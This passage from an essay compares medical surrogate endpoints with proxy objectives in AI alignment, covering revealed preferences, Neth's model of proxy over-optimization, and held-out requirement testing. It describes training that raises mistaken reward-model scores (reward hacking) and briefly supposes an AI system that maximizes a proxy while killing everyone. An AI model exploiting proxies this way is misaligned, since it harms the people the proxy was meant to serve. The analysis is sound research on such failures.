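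The view is also influential in AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rests on revealed preference theory, and that researchers have largely adopted the theory without considering alternatives. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

Choices can be better evidence than words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment, with payments that depended on the results, in which AI agents learned people's preferences from either their past choices or their written instructions. Two choices were enough for the agents to do as well as they did with written instructions, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. This supports collecting choices, but it doesn't show that a person's choices can't be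 mistaken.

Someone who drinks poison, believing it to be water, has not revealed a preference for poison. One could reply that they chose what they believed to be water, but identifying that preference requires knowing their belief, which a record of choices does not contain.

Self-control raises a different problem. Suppose a viewer sets an app to block the film service after 11 pm, then disables it at 11:30. Both actions are choices. One can coherently say that the viewer's preferences changed in between, but the service must still decide which preference to serve. If the viewer regrets the late night and cancels the subscription the next morning, that is a third choice to consider. Economists who distinguish revealed from "normative" preferences would say that behavior can conflict with a person's own goals. John and colleagues agree but acknowledge that the issue is still controversial.

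We can't tell which choices matter from their consistency either. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing some utility function. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But satisfying the axioms doesn't make that function worth maximizing. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that an AI system could satisfy them all and still kill everyone.

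People may also lack a settled preference to reveal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or their own mother. A forced answer looks like a clear preference even if the person is torn. In the paper's simulations, learning people's preferences accurately took considerably fewer questions when they could report indecision.

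Flanigan and Si also show that some priorities concern a whole policy, such as not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group. The right answer in one case then depends on what happens in the others, and they prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from choices between single cases. A defender of revealed preference can accept this and ask people to choose between whole policies instead.

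No experiment can refute the revealed-preference view, because it is a claim about what preference is. But even if the view is correct, behavioral fit is only a surrogate. The endpoint would be what people choose once they can compare the results of different systems, and a good fit to their old choices does not guarantee that they would choose the system that achieved it. The musician's assistant reproduced her choices exactly and then scheduled a rehearsal every day. She would choose a year with concerts over a year of daily rehearsals, so the assistant fails by the standard of her own choices.

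### Training searches for whatever raises the proxy

Training changes a language model in ways that raise its scores from the reward model, even when those scores are mistaken, whereas flecainide's molecules stayed the same whatever the heart monitor showed. Medicine's record may therefore make proxies look safer for AI than they are.

John and colleagues illustrate their general explanation of how proxies fail with the rats of Hanoi. In 1902 French officials there paid residents for dead rats, and later for tails alone. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. John and colleagues argue that pressure toward failure arises when somebody rewards or selects candidates by the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Nobody has to intend to cheat, because selection among passive candidates is enough.

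Drugs meet both conditions. Chemists choose and modify molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein, and companies drop those that don't improve a surrogate in early trials. CAST even selected its patients by the surrogate. AI therefore differs from medicine in degree, but the difference is large. A company takes few compounds into large trials and can't alter them afterwards, whereas developers can adjust a model thousands of times and keep adjusting it after each test.

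The amount of optimization matters because a proxy can be a good guide at first and a bad one later. Neth shows this with a simple model, originally from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which value depends on several features and the proxy measures only some of them. Suppose that true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources impose the constraint

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero.

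If both features start at 3, maximizing the proxy could go as follows:

| Step | x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Use up the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Take some resources from y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Take everything from y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true value first rises and then falls below where it started. More generally, if every feature uses resources, maximizing the proxy drives the unmeasured features to their lowest possible level.

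This isn't always harmful. If both features had started at 2, true value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, under which full optimization must end in a worse state than the present one. It holds if reducing some unmeasured feature from its current level to its minimum would make things worse overall, whatever happened to the other features. This seems likely for something like sleep. The result concerns only where optimization ends, so a developer can't use it to work out how much optimization is too much.

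Neth thinks AI systems are especially at risk because developers optimize them heavily and deploy them widely. One remedy is to stop as soon as true value starts to fall. That requires some sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and a system that lets people switch it off.

Proxies may also do a kind of harm that this model leaves out. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people adopt a simple metric in place of their own richer values. A viewer might start to judge evenings by how many episodes they finished. Neth agrees that something goes wrong here but points out that proxies also have advantages, such as allowing decisions when the real goal is too hard to measure. Value capture would be especially hard to detect with a questionnaire, because people who have adopted the metric will be satisfied when it rises.

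Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy has failed depends on how broadly one looks at the system. Clicks might be a poor proxy for what viewers value but an excellent one for a company's advertising income.

John and colleagues stress that pressure on a proxy does not guarantee that it will fail. The pressure is weaker when the proxy's user also suffers from bad results, as a film service does if unhappy viewers cancel. Drug companies face a similar check from outside when a regulator demands a confirmatory trial.

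This objection is largely right. Medicine's record probably makes heavily optimized proxies look more reliable than they are, and Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in language models. But that makes validation more necessary for AI. It also suggests including the amount of optimization in the definition of an intervention class. A reward model's reliability in choosing the best of 16 answers is weak evidence about a system trained on it for weeks. Developers can make the comparison with drugs closer by freezing a system before they test it.

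### No earlier system is comparable

Doctors can judge baxdrostat by its effect on blood pressure because trials of many earlier drugs validated blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. No such trials exist for, say, the first AI agent to manage a family's finances. Meta-analysis needs many comparable interventions, and there may be none for a new kind of AI system.

Medicine has this problem too. A US government program aims to establish "intrinsic capacity", a combined score for movement, thinking, mood, vitality and the senses, as a surrogate endpoint in trials of aging treatments. The Institute for Progress warns that validating a truly new measure could take decades, since even validating bone density took more than ten years.

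*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need earlier systems. Developers divide what they want into many specific requirements, each with its own test cases, measure of error and pass mark. They train the system on some requirements and test it on others, drawn at random from the same pool.

A self-driving car might be required both to drive much as people do on ordinary roads and to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. With a single average score, slightly better predictions on wide, empty roads could outweigh a 50% chance of hitting a rare obstacle. A separate pass mark for each requirement prevents this, because a high score on one can't make up for failing the other.

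The number of held-out requirements needed can be modest. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and developers want evidence that the system misses no more than 5% of the pass marks by more than 0.1. They need

n = 2 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 120

new requirements, with 35 test cases for each. A system that misses more than 5% of the pass marks by that margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. It takes far more to estimate how much worse the system does on new requirements than on those used in training. If the measure is the average squared amount by which errors exceed the pass marks, the simpler of their two methods needs about 14,000 new requirements for an estimate accurate to within 0.05.

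These guarantees apply only to the pool the requirements are drawn from. If 1% of a film service's pool concerns viewers' sleep, there is a 30% chance that none of the 120 tests will cover it. If none of the pool does, adding more tests won't help. For example, the service might write separate requirements for comedy fans, new subscribers and parents, but measure success on all of them by clicks. A system that plays the cliffhanger series could then pass every test while keeping viewers up late.

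Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that many near-duplicate requirements may leave out something important. They suggest having an AI system write requirements, but that system may share blind spots with the one under test, which they list as an unsolved problem. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used together can all miss a feature that nobody can measure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it succeeds on new ones. If developers use the test results to improve the system, they need fresh requirements to test it again.

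Testing a system on held-out requirements is a useful check on whether it has merely learned to satisfy the requirements used in training. It cannot replace meta-analysis, because the trials in a meta-analysis measure the true endpoint, while held-out requirements are also proxies. For a system unlike any before it, developers have to measure outcomes directly.

### Refusing surrogates also costs lives

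People remember CAST and torcetrapib because the surrogates failed. Ciani and Taylor (2011), in *A more evidence based approach to the use of surrogate end points*, objected to this kind of selection by a writer who had recounted particular failures and recommended that trials collect only final outcomes such as survival. A history of failures also leaves out the patients who die waiting for a drug to be approved. Early approval of HIV drugs reached people who would not have survived a longer delay.

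Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tried to measure the harm done by slow trials. They compared two prostate cancer studies published in 2011. A company funded the 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial in patients with localized cancer. The same pattern appears in their data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. More than 17,000 trials were open to patients with recurrent cancer, but fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. All six approved prevention technologies relied on either surrogates or publicly funded trials.

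Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer delays in bringing treatments to market, a figure they describe as back-of-the-envelope. It depends on how far additional research would have extended lives, and it covers the effect of long delays in general, not of decisions to reject particular surrogates. A surrogate that shortened trials but led doctors to the wrong drugs would not recover those years.

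The objection shows that a total ban on surrogates would be wrong, but the case for validating them doesn't depend on how often they fail. CAST alone shows that a measure can predict deaths among patients and still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a drug.

The outcome of interest also often arrives sooner for AI systems than in medicine. A film service can ask viewers a week later whether they are glad they watched, whereas the localized prostate cancer trial took 18 years. Proxies are harder to avoid for slow outcomes, such as a tutoring system's effect on a child's later education.

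The confidence a developer needs in a proxy depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake. Suppose a developer can release a system now or wait six months for outcome data. A good system brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and a bad one does 2 units of harm a month until someone detects the problem. If detection takes two months, early release is worthwhile when the chance that the system is good exceeds 40%, the point at which expected benefit (6 × 0.4) equals expected harm (4 × 0.6). If detection takes two years, a bad system does 48 units of harm, and the chance must exceed 89%.
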